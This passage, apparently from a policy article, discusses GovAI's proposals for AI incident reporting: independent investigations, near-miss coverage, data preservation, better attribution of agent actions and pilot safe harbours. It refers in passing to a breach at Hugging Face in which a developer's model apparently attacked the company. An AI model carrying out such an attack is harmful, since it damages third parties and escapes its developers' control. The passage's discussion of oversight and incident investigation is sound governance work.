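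GovAI would give investigators a larger role. Its September brief points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI wants coverage of near misses, independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, clear rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to confirm that developers have made their repairs. It also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Investigators would need the full version of a report for most of this. Better attribution would make an incident harder to anonymise, because a victim like Hugging Face could learn sooner whose model had attacked it.

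GovAI also recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. These could ease the fear of penalties, which anonymity among competitors does little to reduce. They would not stop B from copying C's methods, so C would still want the assessor to edit the note. The pilots' designers would also have to decide how much protection a company gets when its own negligence caused the incident, since full protection would give it little reason to prevent the next one.
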